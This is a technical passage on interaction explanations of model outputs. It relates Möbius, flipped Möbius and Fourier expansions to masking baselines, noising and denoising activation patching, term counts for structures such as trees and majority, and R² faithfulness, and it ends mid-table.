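*Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019) gives each part its own probability $p_i$ and relates the coefficients to partial derivatives. The Möbius formula for $f$ also works for fractional $m_i$, and $c_p(S)$ is its derivative with respect to all the parts in $S$, evaluated where every $m_i$ equals $p$. Setting some $p_i$ to 0 and others to 1 gives the mixed codings described above, up to sign.

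Numerical analysts and statisticians use the same constructions for functions of ordinary variables, such as age or temperature. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2009), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, give general formulas for splitting a function of $d$ variables into $2^d$ terms, one per subset. The ingredient they require, which *On the separability of multivariate functions* (2013) writes out, is a rule for removing a variable. The anchored decomposition removes a variable by fixing it at a chosen value. The ANOVA decomposition (short for analysis of variance) removes it by averaging over its values. For a part that masks keep with probability $p$, subtracting this average from $f$ leaves

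$$(m_i - p)\,\bigl[f(\text{part } i \text{ kept}) - f(\text{part } i \text{ masked})\bigr].$$

Doing this for each part in $S$ and averaging over the others gives $c_p(S)$ times the building block for $S$. The Möbius expansion is thus an anchored decomposition whose anchor is the fully masked input, and the flipped version is anchored at the intact input. The Fourier expansion is the ANOVA decomposition for uniform masks. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces ANOVA to Hoeffding in 1948 and Sobol' in 1969, and the anchored form at least as far back as Sobol'.

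### What replaces a masked part

All these expansions describe the same list of outputs. A new baseline value changes the list. Take a model that multiplies two numbers, $x_1x_2$, and explain its output of 6 for the input (2, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), the model computes $(2m_1)(3m_2) = 6m_1m_2$, a pure AND. With a baseline of (1, 1), masking turns each number into 1, so the model computes

$$(1+m_1)(1+2m_2) = 1 + m_1 + 2m_2 + 2m_1m_2.$$

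Two more baselines show how far the description can move:

| Baseline | Neither kept | Only $x_1$ kept | Only $x_2$ kept | Both kept | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | $6m_1m_2$ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | $1 + m_1 + 2m_2 + 2m_1m_2$ |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 2 | 12 | 6 | $4 - 2m_1 + 8m_2 - 4m_1m_2$ |
| (−2, −3) | 6 | −6 | −6 | 6 | $6\chi_1\chi_2$ |

With a baseline of (4, 1), the interaction is negative. With a baseline of (−2, −3), masking a number reverses its sign, and the model becomes a pure parity with one Fourier term and four Möbius terms. The multiplication is the same for every baseline, so it can be described as "AND" or "parity" only relative to a baseline.

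The Fourier coefficients can be used to tell a new baseline from a new coding, because recoding doesn't change their sizes. In this example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes those sizes from 1.5 for all four sets to 3, 1, 1.5 and 0.5.

For the baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, the pair's Möbius coefficient is $(2-b_1)(3-b_2)$. This is the last term of the Taylor expansion of $x_1x_2$ about the baseline, and the other Möbius coefficients are the earlier terms. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses such an expansion to study Möbius coefficients in neural networks.

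Real inputs have no obvious neutral value. Cheng and colleagues replace masked image regions with the average over all samples and masked words with a special token, and acknowledge that such choices can introduce bias. Qin and colleagues point out that average or zero values can leave grey or black dots in an image, which the network can react to, while blurring removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes. For text, they use each model's token for unknown words if it has a suitable one and a padding token otherwise, so the mask differs across their 50 language models. In the Qwen3 family, the 4-billion-parameter models receive an end-of-text token and the 8-billion-parameter models receive a token intended for padding images. Part of any difference between these models' interactions could therefore come from the token.

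Deleting the word instead creates yet another input. "Her acting fails to impress" is a complete, unfavourable sentence, whereas a mask token before "fails" shows that something is missing.

Some researchers learn the baseline instead. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* replaces masked phrases with trained vectors, and Ren and colleagues mention earlier work that chooses the baseline to make the interactions sparse. Choosing it this way shortens explanations, but it makes sparsity weaker evidence about the network, because part of the sparsity comes from the search for a baseline.

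$f$ also depends on the words that a researcher never masks. Qin and colleagues kept the maskable words fixed and changed only the formatting around them, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In their case studies, 60–80% of the large interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

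Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare several replacements for the values of components inside a model: zeros, the average over a dataset, values from a run with random noise added to the input, and values from a run on another prompt. They generally recommend another prompt, because it changes one chosen property and tends to keep the model closer to its normal operation. Zero has no special meaning to a model, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, classifies zeroing as outside the model's normal range by construction. Results with random noise depend on its strength, and with slightly less noise the model can recover the right answer.

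Masking a component by substituting its value from another prompt reveals only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A component that encodes only that the answer should be a country has the same value in both runs, so masking it changes nothing and every coefficient involving it is zero. Zeroing the same component could have a large effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. The effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its values in the two runs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its value in the current run. Neither effect bounds the other without further assumptions.

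### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Activation patching copies values between two runs of a model, one on a clean prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and one on a corrupted prompt that doesn't. Let $m_i = 1$ mean that component $i$ has its clean value and $m_i = 0$ that it has its corrupted value. Noising starts from the clean run and corrupts components, while denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes noising as starting with every state at 1 and denoising as starting with every state at 0.

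Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two hypothetical circuits in which components A and B feed a third component. If the third component computes A AND B, restoring either input alone has no effect, because the other is still corrupted, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If it computes A OR B, restoring either input alone recovers the behaviour, while corrupting only one has no effect. The table adds a plain sum for comparison.

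| Circuit | Rise in output from restoring A alone | Fall in output from corrupting A alone | Möbius coefficient of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Restoring one component measures its coefficient at $p = 0$, and corrupting one measures its coefficient at $p = 1$. Single patches miss an interaction at the end where its description is shortest. An AND is a single Möbius term because no part has an effect on its own at the masked end, so restoring parts one at a time fails to find it. Likewise, an OR is short in the flipped basis, and corrupting parts one at a time fails to find it.

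Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this asymmetry to sort the connections in a circuit. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER, their name for a sum, if it appears in both. They checked the labels on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, by removing one or two connections into the same component. For ANDs, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For ORs, removing one did little damage, and for ADDERs, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

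However, the labels depend on the search. Greedy search gave nearly equal numbers of the three kinds, while methods that learn a mask by gradient descent found far more ADDERs. The two circuits must also be about the same size, or the sorting mislabels sums as ANDs or ORs. Parity has no label of its own. If two inputs combine as an exclusive or, changing either one changes the output in both the clean and corrupted runs, so the method would label them ADDER. The signs of these changes would distinguish them from sums, because restoring one input to the corrupted run raises the output, and so does corrupting one input in the clean run.

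Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the effects of both noising and denoising in trained models. They treat one attention head as the first part and everything that bypasses it as the second, which gives four runs and a two-part value function. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which is the Möbius coefficient of the pair. Their main test case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Restoring (denoising) head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the right name, raised the score for the right name over the wrong one by 2.575. Corrupting (noising) the same head lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore −2.281, which makes the head OR-like, and the coefficient at $p = 1/2$ would be the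 average of the two effects, 1.43. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with almost no effect when restored alone and a clear effect when corrupted.

For sets of heads, Vaidvanathan and colleagues define an interaction by the same formula that Cheng and colleagues use for ORs, so it is minus a flipped Möbius coefficient. A two-part OR has an interaction of +1 and a two-part AND has −1. They paired heads that detect the repeated name, or help to, with heads that use this information, and all 36 pairs had negative interactions, like an AND. One backup head had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the researchers corrupted the main name-copying heads. This interaction is +0.26, which is positive, like an OR. The sign of an effect can also depend on whether the other heads are intact or corrupted. Corrupting all the heads outside the 26-head circuit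 lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted.

Misreading the starting point can reverse an interpretation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablating features three at a time in a model of single-cell biology. The combined effect was less than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and more than the sum in 0.14%. The paper concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates requiring several of them at once. But an AND produces the same pattern when its inputs are ablated from the intact model. If an output of 1 needs all three features, ablating any one lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects sum to 3, while ablating all three still lowers it by only 1. Three interchangeable features would show no effect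 separately and a large effect together, so the combined effect would be more than the sum. The result is therefore at least as compatible with joint dependence as with redundancy.

The corrupted prompt is the baseline, so it also affects the size of these interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by each direction of patching and compared the rankings. Without interactions, the two rankings would agree. The rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names, none repeated. They prove that the interaction is at most the distance the head's value moves, times the distance the bypass moves, times the largest curvature of the rest of the model in between. The multiplication example has the same form, with a curvature of 1 and a pair coefficient of $(2-b_1)(3-b_2)$, the product of the two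 distances.

Treating noising and denoising as two ends of one function also assumes that a mask fixes the value of every component. In practice, unpatched components recompute their values. Suppose that head B copies head A and the output copies B. In the clean run, corrupting either head corrupts the output, so the pair looks like an AND. In the corrupted run, restoring B restores the output directly, and restoring A does so by letting B recompute its clean value, so the pair looks like an OR. The mask "A clean, B corrupted" gives a corrupted output when the researcher patches B in the clean run, but a clean output when the researcher patches A in the corrupted run. Here the two directions measure different value functions, and their disagreement does not come from the choice of basis.

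Single patches from one end also cannot determine an interaction, even when one function describes both ends. In the two-word model, the full sentence scores 6 and masking one word gives −3 or −1. The pair's coefficient is then 10 plus the output with both words masked, which is unknown until someone runs that mask. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study this gap in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They used the way one component feeds another to predict a product term that single patches would barely reveal. In 171 of 185 runs, the term's mean square was more than ten times as large when they patched both components at once.

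A term that single patches would miss can be small in the model. Kadu and colleagues tested one connection in the name-completion circuit. They held the output of a name-copying head fixed, changed an earlier head that feeds it, and measured how much the name-copying head's effect on the answer changed. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size, and a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts again found only small changes. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was unresolved.

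## Which other structures are sparse in each basis?

An AND is sparse in the Möbius basis, an OR in the flipped Möbius basis, and a parity in the Fourier basis. Many larger structures are sums and products of these pieces, and two rules are enough to count their terms. A sum contains the terms of all its pieces, with terms that belong to the same set merged. When functions that depend on different parts are multiplied, their term counts multiply too, because each combination of terms produces its own set.

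| Structure | Fourier | Möbius | Flipped Möbius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model of $n$ parts (at most) | $n+1$ | $n+1$ | $n+1$ |
| Count of $s$ hyperedges with $d$ parts each | $s(2^d-1)+1$ | $s$ | $s(2^d-1)+1$ |
| Coverage of $s$ items by $d$ parts each | $s(2^d-1)+1$ | $s(2^d-1)$ | $s+1$ |
| Maximum of $n$ different positive values | $2^n$ | $2^n-1$ | $n+1$ |
| At least one part from each of $k$ pairs | $4^k$ | $3^k$ | $2^k$ |
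| Tree leaf: $p$ parts present, $q$ absent | $2^{p+q}$ | $2^q$ | $2^p$ |
| Full decision tree of depth $d$ | $(4^d+2)/3$ | $(3^d+1)/2$ | $(3^d+1)/2$ |
| Majority of $n$ parts ($n$ odd) | $2^{n-1}+1$ | $2^{n-1}$ | $2^{n-1}+1$ |
| AND of $k$ parts times parity of $k$ others | $2^k$ | $2^k$ | $4^k$ |

In the hypergraph and coverage rows, all weights are positive and no two groups share a part. The full tree tests a different part at every node and has arbitrary leaf values, so no terms cancel by coincidence.

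### Sums of ANDs and sums of ORs

An additive model is a constant plus a weight for each kept part. Replacing $m_i$ with $(1-\chi_i)/2$ or with $1-(1-m_i)$ changes the constant and the weights but adds no interaction terms, so an additive model has at most $n+1$ terms in any of the three bases.

A hypergraph is a network whose edges, called hyperedges, can join more than two nodes. Let $f(m)$ be the number of hyperedges for which the mask $m$ keeps every node. Each hyperedge contributes one AND of its nodes, so the Möbius expansion has one term per hyperedge. In the other two bases, a hyperedge of $d$ nodes contributes to the coefficients of all $2^d$ subsets of its nodes. Contributions to the same subset have the same sign and cannot cancel, so the number of terms is the number of distinct node sets contained in at least one hyperedge.

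Erginbas and colleagues tested their Möbius algorithm on hypergraphs of this kind. In their digital circuits, gates are nodes and wires are hyperedges, and the largest hyperedge joins 9 to 17 gates, depending on the circuit. In their metabolic networks, compounds are nodes and reactions are hyperedges. These networks have only 29 to 73 hyperedges, but the largest joins 75 to 331 compounds, depending on the network. A single hyperedge of 17 nodes has 131,072 Fourier coefficients, and one of 75 nodes has about $4 \times 10^{22}$.

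Coverage functions are sums of ORs. Each part covers certain items, and $f(m)$ is the total weight of the items that at least one kept part covers. For example, if the parts are retrieved documents and the items are the facts they contain, a fact is available when the mask keeps any document that states it. In the flipped basis, each fact adds one term, for the set of documents that state it, and all the facts share a constant term. Five facts need at most six terms, however many documents repeat them.

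*Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi et al., 2020) interprets these terms as regions of a Venn diagram. The coefficient of a nonempty set of parts is minus the weight of the items that every part in the set covers and no other part covers.

A maximum is a coverage function in disguise. Suppose that a model's score equals the strength of the best document the mask keeps, or 0 if it keeps none, and that three documents have strengths 1, 3 and 4. The score gains 1 if the mask keeps any document, another 2 if it keeps the second or third, and another 1 if it keeps the third. These are three nested ORs. With $u_i = 1-m_i$, the flipped expansion is

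$$4 - u_3 - 2u_2u_3 - u_1u_2u_3,$$

while the Möbius expansion is

$$m_1 + 3m_2 + 4m_3 - m_1m_2 - m_1m_3 - 3m_2m_3 + m_1m_2m_3.$$

Each Möbius coefficient is the smallest strength among the documents in its set, with a plus sign if the set has an odd number of documents and a minus sign if it has an even number. If all the strengths are positive, no coefficient is zero, so 20 documents have 1,048,575 Möbius terms. The flipped expansion has 21 terms, and the Fourier expansion has 1,048,576 because one of the nested ORs contains every document and the ORs' contributions to each coefficient cannot cancel.

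Wendler and colleagues prove a similar bound for preference functions, which combine an additive model with $L$ maxima that describe substitutes and $K$ that describe complements. These functions have at most $1+n+Ln+Kn$ flipped terms. In their example, a tablet and a laptop are worth 2 each and 2 together, while the tablet and a pen worth 1 are worth 4 together. Expanding this example in each basis gives five flipped terms, five Möbius terms and six Fourier terms. The choice of basis makes little difference in this example because no interaction involves more than two items.

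### Sensors and bidders

The same paper measures how large the difference is in realistic problems. It calls all of its transforms Fourier transforms and numbers them. "Model 3" is the ordinary Möbius basis up to signs, "model 4" is the flipped Möbius basis, and "model 5" is the usual Fourier basis.

The first problem was to place sensors that detect contamination in a water network. An earlier project had simulated millions of contamination events and scored how useful each of 12,527 possible sensors would be in each of 3,424 events. The value of a set of sensors is its best sensor's score in each event, summed over all events. Such a sum of maxima is called a facility-location function. Wendler and colleagues selected the sensors with the highest scores and compared their own algorithm for the flipped basis with Fourier expansions. For 20 sensors, they computed the full Fourier expansion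 and kept the largest coefficients. For more sensors, they used a Fourier search algorithm and raised its budget until it ran out of memory.

| Sensors | Flipped terms, with zero error | Function values used | Largest Fourier list | Relative error of that list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 102 | 734 | 524,288 | 0.000001 |
| 50 | 648 | about 10,000 | 9,547 | 0.000108 |
| 100 | 2,308 | about 76,000 | 6,466 | 0.000380 |

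The relative error is the size of the difference between the function and its reconstruction, divided by the size of the function. For 50 and 100 sensors, it is an estimate from 100,000 random sets. With 20 sensors, the largest 512 Fourier coefficients reduced the error to 0.000143, but even half of all possible coefficients left a small error. The flipped basis needed far fewer than the 68,481 terms that 3,424 separate maxima over 20 sensors could produce. Events that rank the sensors in the same order produce the same nested sets, so their terms merge.

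The second problem used simulated bidders who each assign a value to every bundle of goods in an auction of 98 goods. Averaged over 25 runs, representing local bidders' values took 303 flipped terms or 675 Fourier terms, and representing regional bidders' values took 813 or 1,779. Both expansions were exact for these bidders. Neither was exact for national bidders. The flipped expansion had about 1,027 terms and a relative error of 0.015, while the Fourier expansion had 4,170 terms and an error of 0.27. These two errors reflect the algorithms as well as the bases, because the flipped algorithm capped the number of terms carried between steps and the Fourier algorithm had its own sparsity setting.

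A facility-location function is a sum of maxima by definition, so its flipped expansion had to be short, but nothing in the definition of the bidders guaranteed the saving of about half. In a third task, which had no such structure, Wendler and colleagues approximated how informative sets of 46 temperature sensors were, then used the approximations to choose sensors. The flipped and Fourier approximations led to about equally good choices. They conclude that sparsity in the Fourier basis does not imply sparsity in the others, or vice versa.

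### Rules and decision trees

A decision tree tests one part at a time and ends at a leaf, which gives the output. A leaf that requires $p$ parts to be present and $q$ to be absent is the product

$$\prod_{i \in P} m_i \prod_{j \in Q} (1-m_j).$$

A leaf with $p$ required parts and $q$ forbidden parts has $2^q$ terms in the Möbius basis, because each forbidden part doubles the number of terms and each required part leaves it unchanged. The flipped basis reverses these roles, so the leaf has $2^p$ terms. In the Fourier basis, every part doubles the number of terms, so the leaf has $2^{p+q}$. A leaf with five parts of each kind has 32 Möbius terms, 32 flipped terms and 1,024 Fourier terms.

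Products of ORs work the same way. Suppose that a prompt mentions $k$ ideas, each in two alternative words, and the model answers correctly only if the mask keeps at least one word for every idea. An OR of two words has four Fourier terms, three Möbius terms and two flipped terms, so the whole rule has $4^k$, $3^k$ and $2^k$ terms respectively. The flipped basis needs the fewest, but that is still 1,024 terms for ten ideas.

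For a whole tree, let part $i$ be the first one tested, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the subtrees for when it is kept and masked. Then

$$f = f_0 + m_i(f_1 - f_0) = \frac{f_0+f_1}{2} + \chi_i\,\frac{f_0-f_1}{2}.$$

In the first form, the terms of $f_0$ appear twice and those of $f_1$ once, so each level of the tree at most triples the number of Möbius terms. In the second form, the terms of both subtrees appear twice, so each level at most quadruples the number of Fourier terms. A tree of depth $d$ therefore has at most $3^d$ Möbius terms and $4^d$ Fourier terms. Swapping kept and masked gives the same $3^d$ limit for the flipped basis. The counts in the table are lower because the two subtrees share the constant term. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, 29,525 Möbius terms and 349,526 Fourier terms.

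Lopsided trees can favour one basis much more strongly. For example, a chain of $d$ tests that stops at the first masked part computes a weighted sum of nested ANDs, which has $d+1$ Möbius terms. In the other two bases, the longest AND alone has $2^d$ terms.

*SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) uses the Fourier limit to compute Shapley values for tree ensembles. The output of an ensemble of $T$ trees of depth $d$ is the sum of the trees' outputs, so it has at most $T \cdot 4^d$ nonzero Fourier coefficients, none above order $d$. This limit does not depend on the number of parts, so shallow trees are sparse in all three bases when there are many parts.

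Each limit also holds for one more powerful kind of test. *Log-rank and lifting for AND-functions* (Knop, Lovett and colleagues, 2020) proves that a tree of depth $d$ has at most $3^d$ Möbius terms even if each node tests an AND of any number of parts. By the second form above, a tree of depth $d$ whose nodes test parities has at most $4^d$ Fourier terms. The Möbius limit does not hold for parity tests, nor does the Fourier limit hold for AND tests.

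### Majority and other thresholds

Majority outputs 1 if the mask keeps more than half of the parts. For three parts, the expansions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Möbius:}\quad & m_1m_2 + m_1m_3 + m_2m_3 - 2m_1m_2m_3 \\
\text{Flipped:}\quad & 1 - u_1u_2 - u_1u_3 - u_2u_3 + 2u_1u_2u_3 \\
\text{Fourier:}\quad & \tfrac12 - \tfrac14(\chi_1+\chi_2+\chi_3) + \tfrac14\chi_1\chi_2\chi_3
\end{aligned}$$

In the Möbius expansion, each pair has its own term because any two kept parts form a majority. When all three parts are kept, the three pair terms add up to 3, and the last term subtracts 2 to give 1. The flipped expansion follows because the kept parts form a majority exactly when the masked parts do not.

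In general, let $t = (n+1)/2$ be the number of parts needed. Every Möbius coefficient below order $t$ is zero, since the output is 0 whenever the mask keeps fewer than $t$ parts. A set of $s \ge t$ parts has the coefficient

$$(-1)^{s-t}\binom{s-1}{t-1},$$

which is never zero. Exactly half of all sets have at least $t$ parts, so the Möbius expansion has $2^{n-1}$ terms.

The Fourier expansion also uses about half of the sets, but different ones. With outputs of +1 and −1, majority changes sign when the mask changes to its opposite, so every even-order coefficient is zero. *Searching for Regularity in Bounded Functions* (2022) takes from O'Donnell's book a formula for the size of the coefficients at odd order $s$:

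$$\frac{\binom{(n-1)/2}{(s-1)/2}}{\binom{n-1}{s-1}} \cdot \frac{2}{2^n}\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}.$$

This is positive for every odd $s$, so $2^{n-1}$ coefficients are nonzero. If the outputs are 0 and 1, there is also a constant term. With 21 parts, the majority function has more than a million terms in each of the three bases.

A stricter threshold behaves more like an AND. Knop and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires at least $n-1$ of the $n$ parts. Its Möbius expansion has $n+1$ terms, one for each set of $n-1$ parts and one for the full set to correct the total. With 20 parts, this is 21 terms, compared with 1,048,556 in the flipped basis. The Fourier expansion has all 1,048,576 terms because the rule outputs 1 on an odd number of masks (21). A lenient threshold, such as at least two of 20, behaves more like an OR, with few terms in the flipped basis and many in the Möbius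 basis.

### Structures that mix building blocks

Some simple functions are long in all three bases because different parts call for different building blocks. Take an AND of $k$ parts multiplied by a parity of $k$ others:

$$\prod_{i \in A} m_i \prod_{j \in B} \chi_j.$$

The parity of $B$ affects the output only if the mask keeps all of $A$. The Fourier basis splits the AND over $A$ into $2^k$ terms, the Möbius basis splits the parity of $B$ into $2^k$ terms, and the flipped basis splits both, which gives $4^k$ terms. For $k = 10$, that is 1,024 terms in the Fourier and Möbius bases and 1,048,576 in the flipped basis.

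The function needs only one term if different parts can use different building blocks, with $m_i$ for the parts in $A$ and $\chi_j$ for the parts in $B$. Each of the pairs $\{1, m_i\}$, $\{1, \chi_i\}$ and $\{1, 1-m_i\}$ can represent any function of part $i$, so choosing one pair for each part and multiplying across parts gives $2^n$ products that form a basis. There are $3^n$ such bases, which correspond to setting $p$ to 0, ½ or 1 separately for each part in the family of expansions from the previous section.

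Even this larger collection does not represent every simple function sparsely. One example is the sum of an AND of 20 parts and a parity of the same 20 parts. Each part that uses $m_i$ doubles the number of terms needed for the parity, and each part that uses $\chi_i$ doubles the number needed for the AND. The best choice uses $m_i$ for ten parts and $\chi_i$ for the other ten, and it still needs 2,047 terms. Two terms would be enough if a list could contain both the AND and the parity.

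Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett (2025), in *Exact versus Approximate Representations of Boolean Functions in the De Morgan Basis*, construct a similar example from an AND and an OR. (The De Morgan basis is another name for the Möbius basis.) Two selector parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, determine what happens to the others, $y_1, \ldots, y_n$. If the mask keeps only $x_1$, the output is the OR of the others, and if it keeps only $x_2$, the output is their AND. Keeping both selectors gives 1 and keeping neither gives 0. The function can be written as

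$$x_1 - x_1(1-x_2)\prod_i(1-y_i) + (1-x_1)x_2\prod_i y_i.$$

Like tree leaves, these three terms require some parts and forbid others. But the OR needs every $y_i$ in its flipped form, while the AND needs them all in their ordinary form, so any basis that fixes one form for each part needs exponentially many terms.

There are $3^n$ possible leaf products on $n$ parts, since each part can be required, forbidden or left out. A basis has only $2^n$ functions, so the same function can be written as a weighted sum of leaf products in more than one way. For instance, $m_1$ equals $m_1m_2 + m_1(1-m_2)$. A researcher who uses the larger collection gets sums with fewer terms, but has to justify choosing one sum over another.

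### What the counts measure

The number of terms in each basis can also be described without writing out the expansion. For the Möbius basis, the description uses a table with a row for every mask $x$, a column for every mask $y$ and the output $f(x \text{ AND } y)$ in each cell, where $x \text{ AND } y$ keeps only the parts that both masks keep. The rank of this table is the largest number of rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Knop and colleagues prove that the rank equals the number of nonzero Möbius coefficients, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues credit to Buhrman and de Wolf.

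The proof follows from how an AND treats the combined mask. The combined mask keeps all of $S$ exactly when $x$ and $y$ both do, so

$$f(x \text{ AND } y) = \sum_S a(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i \prod_{i \in S} y_i.$$

Each nonzero coefficient adds a table of rank 1. The ANDs over different sets are linearly independent, so the rank of the summed table equals the number of nonzero coefficients.

Parities have the same property if $y$ toggles parts instead of removing them. Toggling takes the exclusive or of the two masks, and $\chi_S(x \text{ XOR } y) = \chi_S(x)\chi_S(y)$, so the rank of the table $f(x \text{ XOR } y)$ is the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients. The same argument works for the flipped basis with $f(x \text{ OR } y)$, where $y$ restores parts.

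An AND of two parts shows the difference. With the masks in the order 00, 10, 01, 11, its tables are

$$f(x \text{ AND } y): \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(x \text{ XOR } y): \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\\0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For an AND of two parts, the AND table has rank 1. The XOR table has rank 4, because each starting mask needs a different $y$ to toggle it to the full mask. For a parity of two parts, the XOR table has rank 1. The AND table is the Hadamard matrix from the first section, which has rank 4 because its four rows are orthogonal.

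Each row of a table describes how the output responds to further changes from one starting mask. The Möbius, flipped and Fourier counts are therefore the numbers of independent responses to removing parts, restoring them and toggling them, respectively. Wendler and colleagues derive their bases from these three operations.

Knop and colleagues study the tables because they describe a communication problem. One person knows $x$, another knows $y$, and they exchange bits until both know $f(x \text{ AND } y)$. The table's rank gives a lower bound on the number of bits they need. Knop and colleagues prove that any rule with outputs 0 and 1 and $r$ Möbius terms can be computed by a tree of AND tests with depth of order $(\log r)^5 \log n$, so a rule with few Möbius terms has a fairly shallow tree. They note that nobody had yet proved the corresponding result for Fourier sparsity and parity tests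 when they wrote.

The proof shows that a set of about $(\log r)^5$ parts overlaps every nonconstant Möbius term. Masking those parts fixes the output, regardless of which other parts are kept. The bound is informative only for very long lists, since $(\log_2 r)^5$ is about 100,000 when $r$ is 1,000. The result also depends on the outputs being 0 and 1. An additive logit with 1,000 nonzero word weights has a term for each word, so removing every term requires masking all 1,000 words.

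## Does a long expansion matter if its coefficients are small or the outputs noisy?

The counts so far include every nonzero coefficient, whether it is 1/1,024 or 1,024. A useful explanation only has to approximate the model's outputs, so it also matters how much accuracy we lose by omitting each term and whether the outputs are precise enough for us to detect the terms at all. For an AND and a parity of ten parts, the answers are quite different from what we would expect from the counts.

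### The cost of leaving out terms

The usual measure of an explanation's accuracy is R², which researchers in this field also call faithfulness. If $g(m)$ is the explanation's prediction for mask $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average output, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \bigl(f(m)-g(m)\bigr)^2}{\sum_m \bigl(f(m)-\bar f\bigr)^2}.$$

An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact, 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means they are worse. *SPEX* estimates R² from 10,000 random masks for each input. *Learning to Understand* does not subtract $\bar f$, which makes no difference if the outputs are centered to average zero, as they generally are in that paper. Otherwise it can make a large difference. If a model outputs 10 or 11 depending on one word, always predicting 10.5 has an R² of 0 with the subtraction and 0.998 without it.

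Parities are orthogonal under uniform masks, which keep each part with probability one half, so the mean squared error from leaving some out is the sum of their squared coefficients. An AND of ten parts is a single term in the Möbius basis, but it has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, all of size 1/1,024. Because these are equal in size, a constant plus any $r$ other parities reaches an R² of $r/1{,}023$. All 637 nonconstant parities of order five or less reach only 0.62, and an R² of 0.9 takes 921 nonconstant parities, so the AND is not even approximately sparse in the Fourier basis.

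Few models consist of a single AND, however. A ten-way AND equals 1 on only one mask in 1,024, so its variance is just 0.00098. Suppose that an eleventh part has an effect of the same size on its own:

$$f(m) = m_{11} + \prod_{i=1}^{10} m_i.$$

The eleventh part adds 0.25 to the variance, so an explanation with only this part and a constant has an R² of 0.996. For the intact input, the model outputs 2 and the explanation predicts 1.001. Omitting the AND therefore lowers R² by 0.004 but leaves out about half of the output the researcher wanted to explain. The AND would account for half of the variance only if its effect were 16 times as large as the eleventh part's.

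A test set of 10,000 uniform masks contains about ten that switch on a given ten-way AND. For a 20-way AND, the set has about a 1% chance of containing even one such mask. *SPEX* also includes a removal test, in which Kang and colleagues mask the most important parts according to the explanation and measure how far the output moves from its intact value. This test starts from the one mask on which every AND is on, so it gives ANDs more weight than uniform masks do.

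A parity written as a sum of ANDs is much more sensitive to missing terms. For ten parts, terms with coefficients as large as 1,024 have to sum to +1 or −1 on every mask. Leaving out the AND over a set of $j$ parts causes an error of size $2^j$ on the masks that keep the whole set. These are a fraction $2^{-j}$ of all masks, so the mean squared error is $2^j$, while the variance of the parity is only 1.

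| Order of the omitted AND | Size of its coefficient | R² with the other coefficients unchanged | R² with the others refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 32 | −31 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 1,024 | −1,023 | 0 |

Even the smallest coefficient is too large to drop if the others stay fixed. Refitting the others removes most of the resulting error, unless the dropped term is the AND over all ten parts. In that case, the remaining ANDs can only represent functions of degree nine or less, and the ten-way parity is orthogonal to all of those.

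The list stays long even with refitting. A refitted sum of the $r$ highest-order ANDs can match the parity exactly on $r$ masks and equal 0 on the others, which gives an R² of $r/1{,}024$. R² rises as slowly with each added AND as it does with each added parity when parities approximate an AND.

### Masking fewer parts

All of these R² values depend on the choice of uniform masks. If the masks instead keep each part with probability 0.9, a ten-way AND is active about a third of the time. The R² values then change substantially, even though the model and its interactions are the same.

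| Ten-way AND | Keep each part with probability 0.5 | Keep each part with probability 0.9 |
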